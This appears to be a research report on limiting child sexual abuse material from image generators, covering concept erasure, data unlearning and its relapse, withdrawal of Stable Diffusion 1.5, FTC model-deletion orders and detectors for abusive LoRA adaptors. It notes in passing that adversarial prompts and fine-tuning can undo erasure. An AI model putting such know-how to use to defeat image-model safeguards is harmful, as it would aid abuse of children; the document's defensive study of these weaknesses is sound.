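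$$\varepsilon_\theta(x,c,t) \;\longrightarrow\; \varepsilon(x,t) - \eta\,\big[\varepsilon(x,c,t) - \varepsilon(x,t)\big]$$

All the terms on the right come from the frozen original. The first, $\varepsilon(x,t)$, is its guess without a prompt, which would lead to an image of no particular subject. The difference in brackets is how the concept's name changes that guess, so it points towards the concept. Subtracting it steers the copy away from the concept, and $\eta$ sets how far.

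Suppose the concept is Van Gogh's style. At one point in the grid, the original model predicts 0.50 without a prompt and 0.60 with the painter's name. If $\eta$ is 1, the target for the copy is $0.50 - (0.60 - 0.50) = 0.40$. After enough training steps toward targets like this, prompting the copy with the painter's name steers it away from his style. Image generators normally add this difference instead of subtracting it, to make a picture follow its prompt more closely.

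Newer generators, called flow-matching models, predict a direction of movement instead of noise. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of ESD adapted to them.

ESD takes into account only the concept it is meant to erase and ignores all others, related or unrelated, which *CRCE* (2025) calls a key limitation. The unwanted content may therefore survive under another description, while harmless content gets worse. The damage depends partly on which weights the developer changes. One variant changes only the layers through which the prompt enters the network, and developers use it for things like painting styles. To erase nudity, they have to use a variant that changes other layers, so that the erasure doesn't depend on particular words. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) reports that the first variant largely preserves other concepts, while the second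 can significantly degrade them.

CSAM is also an awkward concept to erase because it combines two others, children and sexual content. Erasing only the combination leaves both parts in place, but a model that can no longer draw children is of little use for many ordinary purposes. Naming CSAM as the concept to erase also carries a legal risk. The model itself generates the partly noisy pictures in step 2, so the developer might be making the computer produce unfinished CSAM. Erasing adult sexual content avoids that risk and removes one of the two parts.

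### Training a model to forget particular pictures

Alberti and colleagues developed a data unlearning method called SISS, and cite the discovery of abuse images in LAION's data as one reason such methods are needed. SISS combines two simpler approaches. One is to train the model further on only the remaining pictures, which keeps its quality but makes it forget very slowly. The other is to train the model to do worse on the unwanted pictures, which makes it forget quickly but soon ruins everything else it generates.

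Let $n$ be the number of pictures in the dataset and $k$ the number to forget. $E_X$ is the average denoising error over the whole dataset and $E_A$ the average over the pictures to forget. The method minimises

$$L = \frac{n}{n-k}\,E_X - (1+s)\,\frac{k}{n-k}\,E_A$$

If $s$ is zero, this equals the average error over the remaining pictures, so minimising it means training further on them. A positive $s$ gives extra weight to the second term, which pushes the model to do worse on the pictures to forget. For LAION-5B, with 2,236 suspect links among 5.85 billion, $k/(n-k)$ is about one in 2.6 million, so the second term would have almost no effect without the extra weight. In their experiments, Alberti and colleagues set the second term's push on the model's weights to about 10% of the first's. They also compute both terms from a single noisy picture, which halves how often the network has to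 run.

They first tested SISS by removing six faces, one at a time, from a model trained on 30,000 celebrity photographs. To measure forgetting, they added noise to the chosen photograph, had the model remove the noise and compared the result with the original. The similarity score was 0.87 before unlearning and stayed there after further training on the other faces. Training the model only to do worse on the chosen face lowered the score to 0.02 but worsened FID, the standard measure of picture quality, from 30 to 334 (lower is better). SISS lowered the similarity score to 0.36 and FID to 25.

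In a second test, the researchers compared SISS with retraining. They trained a model on pictures of handwritten digits, with copies of one picture of a T-shirt making up 1% of the data. The model drew the T-shirt in 0.74% of its output. After SISS, it drew no T-shirts in about 30,000 pictures, the same result as a model retrained without the T-shirt.

The third test used Stable Diffusion and 45 captions known to make it copy a training picture. SISS succeeded on nearly 90% of the captions, where success meant that none of 16 new pictures was a copy and quality stayed above a set minimum. The researchers had first altered the captions by hand so that the model didn't copy every time, which made the test easier.

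Alberti and colleagues call SISS the first method to unlearn data with theoretical guarantees. The guarantees cover the quantity that SISS minimises and the preservation of quality, but not whether the result matches a model retrained without that data. SISS is therefore still approximate unlearning.

### Do forgotten pictures stay forgotten?

Hash lists keep growing, so a developer who relied on unlearning would have to repeat it whenever someone identified another abuse image. Alberti and colleagues removed 50 faces in a row and found that picture quality remained good. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, checked whether faces removed early in such a sequence stayed forgotten. They removed up to 300 faces from the celebrity model, one after another, then tested all of them again, and did the same with 30 pictures that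 Stable Diffusion had memorised.

They compared six methods, including their own, LASTING. EraseDiff, an older method, trains the model to output random noise when given a picture it should forget. *ReTrack* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2025) steers the model from the unwanted picture towards the pictures most similar to it. The table shows four of the six methods, and the other two had results in the same range for pictures that returned.

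| Method | Faces forgotten at the end | Forgotten faces that returned | Stable Diffusion pictures forgotten at the end | Forgotten pictures that returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISS | 92% | 8% | 67% | 22% |
| EraseDiff | 45% | 54% | 62% | 31% |
| ReTrack | 43% | 50% | 93% | 7% |
| LASTING | 97% | 3% | 88% | 6% |

A picture counts as returned if the model no longer reproduced it right after it was deleted, but did so again after the final deletion. The later deletions alone caused this, as nobody had attacked the model or trained it on the picture again.

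No method was reliably best. ReTrack did very well on Stable Diffusion but badly on faces. Results also depended heavily on which pictures were removed. When Kim and colleagues used SISS to remove three different sets of 200 faces, 5.5%, 20.5% and 14.5% of them returned. The Stable Diffusion test used only 30 pictures, so a few more returning would change its percentages noticeably.

Some methods also damaged the rest of the model. After 300 deletions, EraseDiff had an FID of 135 (lower is better), compared with 22 for SISS and 23 for LASTING. On Stable Diffusion, SISS ended with a quality score of 0.37, just above the 0.35 minimum Alberti and colleagues had set for success.

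Kim and colleagues found a likely sign of which pictures will return after unlearning. A model may no longer restore the exact picture but still do well on a slightly altered version of it, and pictures for which this was true were more likely to return. LASTING finds the altered version that the model restores best and trains the model not to restore it. This explains why its unlearning lasts better, but it does not guarantee that the pictures will not return.

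It is also slow. LASTING took about 16 minutes per face on one graphics processor, and at that rate 2,236 images would take

$$\frac{2{,}236 \times 960 \text{ seconds}}{3{,}600} \approx 600 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

The low-cost training run in *Stretching Each Dollar* took roughly 500 GPU-hours and produced a model about the size of early Stable Diffusion. The comparison with unlearning is inexact because the processors were different, and a developer could use a faster unlearning method or remove many images at once. Still, it is unclear whether careful unlearning takes less computing than retraining a model of this size, though it probably does for the largest generators.

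Comparable figures for concept erasure would be hard to apply to CSAM. UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark that Alberti and colleagues cite, measures how well methods erase painting styles and objects. A style is a simpler target than CSAM, which combines two concepts that the model also needs separately. Even so, Kim and colleagues note that in earlier work, erased styles rebounded as more styles were erased.

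### Why abuse images are a harder case

Data unlearning requires the images that the model is meant to forget. An American company must preserve the images it reports, but it probably may not train on them, and unlearning is a form of training. *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints* (2025) criticises earlier methods for assuming access to the full training set, and offers one that needs only the images to be forgotten. With CSAM, a developer can easily get ordinary images but probably can't use the ones that this method needs.

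Substitutes for the pictures don't solve this problem. A hash contains too little information to train on. Kale and colleagues say that developers may in certain cases extract embeddings from abuse images found on their platforms to train detection tools, but the unlearning method SISS needs the image itself or the compressed grid that Stable Diffusion trains on. The autoencoder can turn that grid back into a picture, so the grid would probably count as the image under American law. Alberti and colleagues lacked suitable training pictures for Stable Diffusion, so they had the model generate 128 images per caption. Some were copies of the picture it was meant to forget, and generating such copies of an abuse image would be a crime.

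A hotline such as NCMEC could in principle do the unlearning for a developer. It is allowed to train on the images but not to generate CSAM, so it couldn't use the usual tests of whether the unlearning had worked. For example, Alberti and colleagues' similarity test would produce a near copy of the abuse image if the unlearning had failed.

The usual tests would also reveal little about unlearning for most abuse images. They measure whether a model has stopped copying a picture, but early Stable Diffusion probably couldn't copy any particular abuse image from LAION-5B, so it would pass before any unlearning took place. The images would still have a slight influence spread over many weights, which the tests on faces and memorised pictures weren't designed to detect.

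Developers cannot list unreported abuse images among the pictures to forget, so these images stay among the pictures that the method tries to preserve. SISS would go on training the model on them. ReTrack could do worse, because it steers the model towards the nearest neighbours of each forgotten picture, which may include other pictures of the same victim. A developer could reduce this risk by drawing the pictures to preserve only from a carefully filtered dataset. Concept erasure avoids the problem because it works from a description, which covers reported and unreported images alike.

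### What unlearning can't promise

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) argues that unlearning is not a general solution to the legal and policy problems of generative AI. It distinguishes between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the output, and argues that people often expect one method to do both. A model can produce something very like a removed picture by generalising from the pictures that remain. A model that no longer produces something may still contain the information needed to produce it.

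After a concept is removed from an image generator, the model may still be able to produce it by combining other concepts it has learned. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a method for removing concepts, trains the model to respond differently to a concept, but its formula doesn't require the model to lose the underlying knowledge. Kale and colleagues report that adversarial prompts can defeat erasure. Later fine-tuning also often brings back what developers have suppressed. In text models, this usually happens within a few hundred steps, according to O'Brien and colleagues.

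A developer who publishes a model's weights can't rely on erasure, because anyone can fine-tune the model to undo it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an attempt to prevent this by altering the weights before release so that they resist fine-tuning for unwanted purposes. Like other such defences, this is hard to apply to CSAM because there is a lack of lawful examples.

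Unlearning may also be inadequate as a legal remedy. Alberti and colleagues acknowledge that their method might not satisfy copyright law, because it uses the protected pictures to remove them. The same problem arises with photographs of victims, many of whom might reasonably object to the images being used in training again.

Erasure is much more useful on a hosted service, where suppressing the output helps even if the model retains the knowledge. Users normally can't change the weights, and the company can combine erasure with prompt filters and checks on finished images, so a request has to get past all three. The company can also replace an erasure that turns out to be weak.

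### Civitai's use of erasure

Civitai provides the clearest example of erasure in commercial use. Its users can download models that others have made, or generate pictures on the site with models that Civitai runs on its own servers. When Civitai announced its "semi-permeable membranes" (SPMs) in April 2024, it called them revolutionary and said they could disable a model's ability to generate CSAM.

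An SPM is a small adaptor that works much like a LoRA but suppresses a concept instead of adding one. Its correction to each table of weights has the smallest possible width, so in the earlier example of a table with a million numbers, $B$ and $A$ would together have 2,000 numbers instead of 16,000. According to Civitai's published code documentation, training an SPM requires no images, and the file for an early version of Stable Diffusion takes up 1.7 megabytes. An SPM made for one model also works on models derived from it, which is useful for a platform that has a huge number of derived models and has never seen their training data.

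Civitai trains separate SPMs for different concepts and merges them into one. According to the documentation, an SPM loaded as an ordinary LoRA affects unrelated concepts more, because a mechanism that normally limits its influence is inactive. The documentation doesn't cover whether Civitai's merged version has this drawback.

The protection applied only to pictures generated on Civitai's servers. Portnoff (2024), in *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*, noted that the models offered for download had no such requirement, and that Civitai would have to extend the protection to them to meet its commitments. These models included Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its descendants. By the time of Thorn's *Safety by Design Annual Progress Report* (2025), Civitai had extended its approach to one series of models and was testing it on the rest of that family. By Civitai's own count, it had also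 removed 282 models that could produce CSAM or other material sexualising children, 15 of which had returned with mitigations.

Extending SPMs to downloads would probably achieve less than using them on the server, because someone who runs a downloaded model controls the weights and any adaptor that comes with them. For some models, Civitai has taken the more effective step of allowing generation only on its own servers, where its filters and SPMs apply.

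Civitai has published no figures on how many abuse images its SPMs prevent, and such figures would be hard to obtain lawfully. In *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), an account of its moderation, the company describes SPMs as adaptors that could stop a model from generating certain combinations of content. Blocking combinations is the right aim if composition is the main danger. At the start of 2025, Civitai used SPMs alongside keyword rules and an outside service that checked prompts. It said of the whole system, "It worked. Mostly," but complained that each new threat took days of engineering work. In March 2025 it added a model that inspects the generated pictures. Its list of the safeguards running in November 2025 includes this kind of inspection and CSAM detection in partnership with Thorn, but no longer mentions SPMs. Civitai doesn't say whether it has stopped using them.

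## What does withdrawing a model's weights achieve?

A developer that can't repair a contaminated model can withdraw it. This ends the use of a closed model, but if the weights are open, it removes only the official copy. The best-documented case is Stable Diffusion 1.5, which its publisher took down 22 months after release.

### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

According to Thorn's reconstruction, the New York company Runway released Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022, building on earlier work with a research group at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich. Stability AI supplied the computing power and, together with Hugging Face, had funded LAION-5B.

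Stability AI at first disputed the right to publish the model. *Legal issue(s)*, a discussion thread from the model's original Hugging Face page, records that the company asked for the model's removal as a leak of its intellectual property, then withdrew the request.

In his December 2023 report, Thiel recommended that models based on version 1.5 without safety measures be "deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible" (quoted in Courthouse News, *AI text-to-image generators being trained on images of child sexual abuse*). He was asking platforms to stop offering these models, and he didn't expect every copy to disappear. Lloyd Richardson of C3P said of the copies on people's own computers, "We can't take that back" (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023, *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*).

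The model stayed online for another eight months. In the summer of 2024, two AI safety specialists, David Evan Harris and David Willner, began asking companies why they still hosted it. Their IEEE Spectrum essay, *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), reports that the model was downloaded from Hugging Face more than 6 million times in the month before its removal, more than any other image generator there. Hugging Face told them about its safety tools but didn't directly say why it hosted the model.

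Runway removed the model from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION released its cleaned dataset. The company called this a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Harris had contacted Runway with questions only days earlier, and Thorn thinks they probably prompted the removal. Nobody has confirmed this, and Runway's explanation may be true.

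Runway didn't mention abuse images in its explanation, so it gave other platforms little reason to follow. Thorn found no similar removals elsewhere. One platform that kept the model told Harris and Willner that it didn't know what data the model was trained on and would act only on evidence of misuse. This was a poor answer, because the link to LAION-5B was public and researchers had documented the misuse in June 2023.

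### What changed after the removal

A developer that withdraws a model usually stops supporting it too. Software that fetches the weights from the official page fails until someone points it to another copy, and new users no longer see the model offered as a standard option. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes sharing weights as irreversible, but says removal by hosting platforms is still a significant barrier for many casual malicious users.

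Published figures allow only a rough comparison of downloads before and after the withdrawal. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study of models made to depict real people, reports over 3 million downloads of version 1.5 a month. The official copy was gone by then, so people must have been downloading a copy that someone else had uploaded. Taken at face value, this figure and the one from before the withdrawal mean that downloads fell by about half.

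The removal may not have caused all of that fall. Users were already moving to newer models, and download counts can include repeated downloads of the same file by software. Even if the removal caused the whole fall, 3 million downloads a month is a lot for a model its publisher has withdrawn.

The removal had even less effect on models derived from version 1.5. These come in two forms. A derived checkpoint is a complete model with its own full set of weights,

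$$W' = W + \Delta W$$

where $W$ stands for the original weights and $\Delta W$ for the changes made by further training. It works whether or not anyone still offers $W$. A LoRA adaptor, by contrast, does nothing without a suitable base model. If every copy of $W$ disappeared, the adaptors made for it would stop working, but a user needs only one surviving copy.

Hawkins and colleagues counted 10,991 variants of Stable Diffusion models on two platforms, excluding rarely downloaded ones and plain copies of the base models. Their count covers the whole Stable Diffusion family, including later versions.

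*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a newer survey unrelated to the dataset of the same name, looked only at models advertised for uses that platforms prohibit or restrict. It found 23,947 of them on eight platforms by May 2026. About three-quarters were for sexual content, and the researchers' classifier put 1,105 in a category for sexual content involving minors. About 95% of the models were LoRA adaptors.

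Of the 22,135 that named their base model, 4,812 (22%) used Stable Diffusion 1 or 2. Most of these probably used version 1. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports more than 179,000 search results for sexual content linked to version 1, compared with 128 for version 2, which Stability AI had trained on filtered data. Nearly two years after Runway removed its model, thousands of harmful models built on the early versions were still available, though many may be old uploads that few people still use.

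### How removed models come back

Platforms also ban derived models, and many of these reappear elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found 997 models still available through an archive site after their original platform had removed them. These made up 12% of the harmful models listed on the archive. 404 Media reported that users re-uploaded more than 5,000 models of real people to a second platform after the first had banned them.

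Stricter rules can prompt people to quickly copy models to other sites. One platform tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025, and many of its harmful models appeared on the archive site the next day. The rules hardly slowed uploads of harmful models to the platform itself, where Wang and colleagues counted 451 new ones in April and 446 in May.

About 41% of the harmful models in the survey were mirrored from another platform, but 85% of those mirrored entries were on the archive site, which lists only models from elsewhere. The other platforms copy from one another much less.

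A developer can try to remove unofficial copies by asserting copyright. Meta sent copyright takedown requests to people who had posted Llama, its family of text models, without permission. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Meta gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the requests. A developer that published its model under an irrevocable open licence would have an even weaker case, because it has already given everyone permission to share it.

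Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn has suggested that platforms treat models that offenders misuse like abuse images, sharing hashes of them and blocking matching uploads. In 2023 she told O'Brien and Hadero that nobody was doing this. Wang and colleagues recommended much the same in 2026, and added that platforms should tell one another when they remove a model. Shared hashes would work well against exact copies of a withdrawn base model, but not against its derivatives.

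### Withdrawing a closed model

The owner of a closed model has none of these difficulties, as a case from June 2026 shows. It concerned national security and had nothing to do with CSAM. The US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, recounts what followed:

1. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.
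2. It trained a classifier to block the method of bypassing safeguards that had worried the government.
3. It restored access in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

The owner of a contaminated image generator that runs as a hosted service could take it offline and bring it back with a model retrained on cleaned data. If the weights were open, each user would decide whether to switch to the retrained model, and an offender would have no reason to do so.

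Taking a model offline doesn't delete it. The company still has the weights and could use them internally or lose them in a leak. Someone who objects to a company profiting from pictures of their abuse would want the weights destroyed as well.

### Orders to delete a model

American regulators have several times ordered companies to destroy models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, first did so in 2019, in a case against the political data firm Cambridge Analytica. The firm had misrepresented how it would use information collected through a Facebook app. The order covered the data and "any algorithms or equations" derived from it, according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*.

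The Everalbum case is closer to image generators. Everalbum, which made a photo storage app, had used customers' pictures without proper consent to develop facial recognition. Its settlement with the FTC required it to delete the models and the embeddings of people's faces within 90 days. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". The World Privacy Forum agreed, arguing that a company that is allowed to keep such a model also keeps what it gained by acting improperly.

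WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo ran a weight-loss app that collected children's data without their parents' consent. A 2022 settlement with the FTC required the companies to destroy any models built even partly with that data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that the FTC demanded this although the case wasn't about algorithms. Settlements with the education company Edmodo and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid followed, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

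The FTC seems to have relied on the companies' statements that they had complied. Everalbum, by then called Paravision, confirmed the deletion in a report to the FTC in January 2022. Mintz treats this report as proof that such orders lead to the destruction of algorithms. WW and Kurbo had to submit a sworn statement under penalty of perjury. The threat of prosecution gives a company good reason to tell the truth, but it can't disclose copies it doesn't know about, such as a forgotten backup or one that an employee took home.

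None of these five cases involved CSAM, and none seems to have involved weights that the company had already published. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) described it as unknown how the FTC would treat a company ordered to delete a model it had already released openly. Such an order would bind the company, but generally not other people who had downloaded the model. It would mainly end official distribution, as Runway's voluntary removal did.

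The reasoning behind the orders applies easily to CSAM, since a company has even less claim to benefit from abuse images than from customers' photographs. The legal basis is less certain. In the Everalbum and WW cases, each company collected data from its own users and either deceived them or failed to get required consent. A developer that unknowingly scraped an abuse image had no dealings with the child in it, so a regulator might need a different law.

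Few laws outside consumer protection would help. Perez examined forty laws, standards and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and only seven contained binding requirements on stopping a system.

### Is it worth withdrawing a model that has already spread?

Harris and Willner argue that even harmless uses of Stable Diffusion 1.5 revictimise the children whose pictures went into its training. Thorn argues, more carefully, that training on abuse images gives a model different weights from those it would otherwise have had, so the images have helped to shape everything it generates. Thorn wants platforms to remove these models and their derivatives, and to restore them only after someone has rebuilt them without CSAM.

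The argument is stronger as an objection to using the images at all, even if they barely affect the output. A platform that offers the model continues that use, and it can end its own part by withdrawing the model, whatever other people do with their copies. That is a good reason to withdraw a model even if doing so doesn't hinder any offender. It assumes that the model was trained on the abuse images, which Thorn states as fact but the public record doesn't settle.

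Withdrawal does much less to prevent new abuse images, because committed offenders already have the model. Thorn reports that the models they use most are derivatives of version 1.5, made mainly by hobbyists and informal groups, who have less reputation to lose than a company. It says that even if version 1.5 had been trained without abuse images, the benefit would have been limited unless the makers of these derivatives had also followed safe practices.

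Offenders can also switch to other models. *Video Deepfake Abuse* found over 300,000 search results for sexual content linked to a later Stability AI model, far more than for version 1. In Wang and colleagues' survey, more than half of the harmful models that named a base used one of two families derived from that later model. Most of the harmful models in the survey would still work if every copy of version 1.5 were deleted.

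Withdrawal also hinders research. Thiel, who called version 1.5 a "toxic base-level model", told Hendrix that researchers still need to study how it was made and how the abuse images affected it. Platforms could end public downloads but still give vetted researchers access.

On balance, platforms should still withdraw the model. Withdrawal takes little effort, probably deters some casual offenders, and ends the platforms' own use of the victims' pictures. It would have done far more good in the autumn of 2022, before people had built thousands of models on version 1.5. Stability AI requested a takedown at about that time, but over intellectual property. The stronger reason for withdrawal emerged only with the Stanford audit, more than a year later.

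## How can a model be checked without generating illegal images?

Platforms need to find models made for producing CSAM before they can remove them. Developers normally check a model for a harmful ability by prompting it and looking at the output, but generating CSAM is a crime in the United States, even for testers. Hotlines such as NCMEC are not allowed to do it either. Kale and colleagues write that some developers test harmless substitutes instead, while others avoid testing for CSAM.

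Prompting would be a poor way to check the models on a sharing platform even if it were legal. It tests only the prompts somebody thought of, and a person has to look at the results. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from Civitai that hundreds of thousands of new LoRA adaptors were trained in a single month.

### Harmless stand-ins

Researchers can test a legal concept in place of the illegal one, as Creţu and colleagues did with a child wearing glasses. Anyone can run or repeat such a test, show the pictures to raters and publish them. Stand-ins work best for general questions about how models behave, such as whether they can combine two concepts that never appeared together in training. They are much less reliable for estimating a specific number, such as how many attempts a user would need, because that number varies with the concepts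 tested.

A good stand-in resembles the real case in whatever the test is meant to measure. For a method that should detect CSAM models, the apparent age of faces is a better choice than glasses, since telling children from adults is half of the task. Even a well-chosen stand-in can't prove that a result applies to the real case, so someone with lawful access has to check it against the real material.

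### Testing each part separately

A model can produce CSAM by combining two concepts that are usually legal on their own, children and adult sexual content, so a tester can check whether it can produce each one separately. If it can't produce one of them, it can't combine them, at least until someone fine-tunes it. If it can produce both, the tester should assume it can also combine them. Many ordinary generators can produce both, so this test can't identify the models that someone has specialised for abuse images.

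The sexual half of the test also carries a legal risk. *Systematic Analysis of the Unintentional CSAM-Generation-Potential of Text-to-Image Models* (Göller and Steinebach, 2026) measured how often image generators show people who look underage when every prompt specifies adults. ATHENE (2026), the German research centre behind the study, reports that it used 400,000 erotic images generated with six widely used models. Age-estimation software classified some of the people as minors for all six models, up to 36% in the worst case.

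A generated person has no date of birth to check the software's estimate against, so that figure is not a rate of CSAM. But a developer who generates thousands of sexual images of adults will probably end up with some that a court could consider illegal. ATHENE warns that even unintentional possession of such images can be an offence in Germany.

### How Gaussian probing works

Suriyakumar and colleagues, a group from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, developed a method that examines the inside of a model and produces no pictures. They published it in April 2026. It answers a narrow question, whether someone trained a particular LoRA adaptor directly on CSAM. It relies on activations, the numbers that a network's layers compute on the way from input to output:

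1. The software loads the adaptor into its base model.
2. It creates a grid of random noise, like the one from which the generator normally starts a picture. It gives the model no prompt.
3. The model removes noise from the grid in 30 steps. At each step, the software records the activations in a few chosen layers.
4. The software repeats this with other random grids, usually 512 in all, and averages the activations over all steps and grids.
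5. A simple classifier, trained on the averages of adaptors whose content is known, sorts the new adaptor into one of three groups: ordinary, adult sexual content or CSAM.

For an adaptor $\Delta$, the average for one layer is

$$\Phi(\Delta) = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t(\Delta, \nu_j)$$

where $\nu_j$ is one of the $m$ noise grids and $H_t$ stands for the activations at step $t$ of $T$. With 512 grids and 30 steps, the average covers 15,360 sets of activations.

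The method works because an adaptor changes how the network responds to any input, including pure noise. If the adaptor changes the weights only slightly, the activations change roughly in proportion. Adaptors that learned similar things should therefore shift the activations in similar directions.

Other researchers adjust the inputs to get the clearest possible signal. Suriyakumar and colleagues used random inputs instead, because adjusted ones might lead the model to generate CSAM, and a court might treat the adjustment as evidence of intent to generate it. They also rejected an earlier method that generates no images, because it needs some pictures of the concept it looks for.

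The method never runs the autoencoder, so no picture appears. The last denoising step still leaves a compressed grid, which might count as an image under American law. The method doesn't need this grid, so a platform could discard it immediately, but the platform would be wise to get legal advice before running the method on suspected adaptors. Reading the averages should not raise this problem, since they mix thousands of sets of activations.

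### What the test found

The researchers first tested Gaussian probing on legal material. They trained about 1,000 adaptors on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography that had been screened for CSAM. The method separated the two groups well. The researchers then checked whether it was only picking up quirks of particular image collections by using it to distinguish adaptors trained on different collections of the same kind. For two of the three base models it did little better than chance, which suggests that it responds mainly to what the pictures show.

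The researchers then tested the method on adaptors specialised for CSAM. Authorised organisations kept these adaptors throughout, so the researchers never possessed them. For comparison, they used about 1,000 ordinary and adult adaptors from Civitai.

| | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | A later Stability AI model | A newer, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM adaptors tested | 18 | 34 | 74 |
| CSAM adaptors found | 18 | 34 | 74 |
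| Ordinary adaptors wrongly flagged | under 1% | under 1% | 4.2% |
| Noise grids per adaptor | 512 | 512 | 4 |

The method found every CSAM adaptor, a recall of 100%, but the samples are small. If a detector misses a share $q$ of such adaptors, the chance that it nevertheless finds all $n$ in a sample is $(1-q)^n$. This chance falls below 5% once $q$ exceeds

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is about 15% for 18 adaptors, 8% for 34 and 4% for 74. The results are therefore compatible with a detector that misses up to one in seven CSAM adaptors for Stable Diffusion 1.5. These limits also assume that the adaptors were typical of those in circulation. Outsiders can't judge this, because the paper deliberately withholds where they came from.

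For the newer model, security and computing limits allowed only four noise grids per adaptor. An average over four grids has about 11 times as much random error as an average over 512, which may partly explain the higher rate of false alarms. The method also classified about 2% to 4% of the adult adaptors as CSAM. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that some of these had been trained on CSAM and were therefore classified correctly.

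MIT's own news article, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* (Zewe, 2026), describes the result as "100 percent accuracy". That figure is true only of the CSAM adaptors and leaves out the false alarms. Suriyakumar and colleagues more cautiously present the result as evidence that the groups can be separated under the conditions they tested.

The study also shows that good results on a stand-in such as adult content can fail to carry over to CSAM. It compared Gaussian probing with a simpler method that classifies adaptors by a compressed version of their raw weights. In tests on image collections that the classifiers had not seen, the simpler method was better at recognising adult content for two of the three base models. It did much worse on the CSAM adaptors. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random CSAM adaptor above a random legal one, was between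 0.68 and 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute this to the small number of CSAM adaptors available for training.

### False alarms among 100,000 uploads

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 new adaptors, 100 of them trained on CSAM. A detector finds all 100 but also flags 1% of the others. The number of false alarms is

$$99{,}900 \times 0.01 \approx 1{,}000$$

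Suppose 100 of 100,000 adaptors had trained on CSAM and a test flagged all of them. With a 1% false-alarm rate, about one flagged adaptor in 11 would be a real find. A 4.2% rate would produce about 4,200 false alarms, and one flag in 43 would be real. If only ten adaptors had trained on CSAM, even the 1% rate would give one real find per 101 flags.

Reviewing 1,000 false alarms at 15 minutes each would take one person about six weeks, which is manageable. Deciding what to look at is harder, because generating pictures to settle the matter is illegal. The reviewer is left with the adaptor's description, its sample images and the uploader's other models, all of which may be uninformative. A platform could instead refuse every flagged adaptor, which would stop about 1,000 people from sharing something harmless. That seems acceptable if it blocks 100 CSAM models, as long as the platform doesn't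 also treat those people as suspects. Amazon's withdrawn reports are a warning against sending unreviewed flags to NCMEC.

### Reading the weights directly

In July 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published a method that doesn't run the model at all. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, look for the main thing that an adaptor adds to the network's calculations. In the simplest case, an adaptor's correction to a table of weights is $\Delta W = \gamma\, w a^\top$, and it changes the response to an input $x$ by

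$$\Delta W x = \gamma\,(a^\top x)\,w$$

The more closely the input matches the list of numbers $a$, the more strongly the adaptor responds. The adaptor then adds the list $w$, and $\gamma$ sets the overall strength. The method tries to recover the direction of $w$, because that direction should depend on the subject the adaptor learned.

A real correction is a sum of several such terms. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition finds the strongest term, and $u_1$ is the direction of that term's $w$. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the software computes $u_1$ for 16 tables of weights and joins the results into a list of 12,480 numbers. A simple classifier then uses these lists to sort the adaptors. All of these steps can run on an ordinary processor.

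The two methods have been tested on very different material. None of the adaptors that Africa and colleagues trained had anything to do with CSAM or sexual content. Their main test used 957 harmless ones in seven categories, including birds, landscapes, textures and computer-generated faces of different apparent ages. They also ran Gaussian probing on harmless adaptors for comparison:

| | Gaussian probing | Weight-based method |
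|---|---|---|
| Needs to run the model | yes | no |
| CSAM adaptors tested | 126 | none |
| AUROC, seven categories | 0.986 | 0.976 |
| AUROC, apparent age of faces | 0.967 | 0.993 |
| AUROC, kinds of animal | 0.860 | 0.987 |

The weight-based method was clearly better at telling similar subjects apart. The comparison may somewhat understate how well Gaussian probing works, because Africa and colleagues used a single-layer version, while Suriyakumar and colleagues got their best results by combining several layers. The two methods make partly different mistakes, and combining them raised the AUROC for the seven categories to between 0.993 and 0.995.

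Africa and colleagues then gave the age classifier 627 adaptors that had nothing to do with age. It never assigned one to an age group with more than 70% confidence. By the same calculation as before, this is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.5%. Each of these adaptors had learned a single concept, and real uploads are messier.

A detector for apparent age would also correctly flag a harmless adaptor trained on pictures of children. To find CSAM adaptors, a platform would need to combine the age detector with a detector for sexual content. The study didn't test such a combination, so the paper's title overstates what its experiments show. Africa and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't guarantee success on adaptors that involve both children and sexual content.

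Still, anyone can lawfully build and test the age detector, and it needs little data. Its AUROC was about 0.87 with three training examples per category and levelled off near 0.97 with 80. An obvious next step is for the organisations that hold the 126 CSAM adaptors to try the weight-based method on them.

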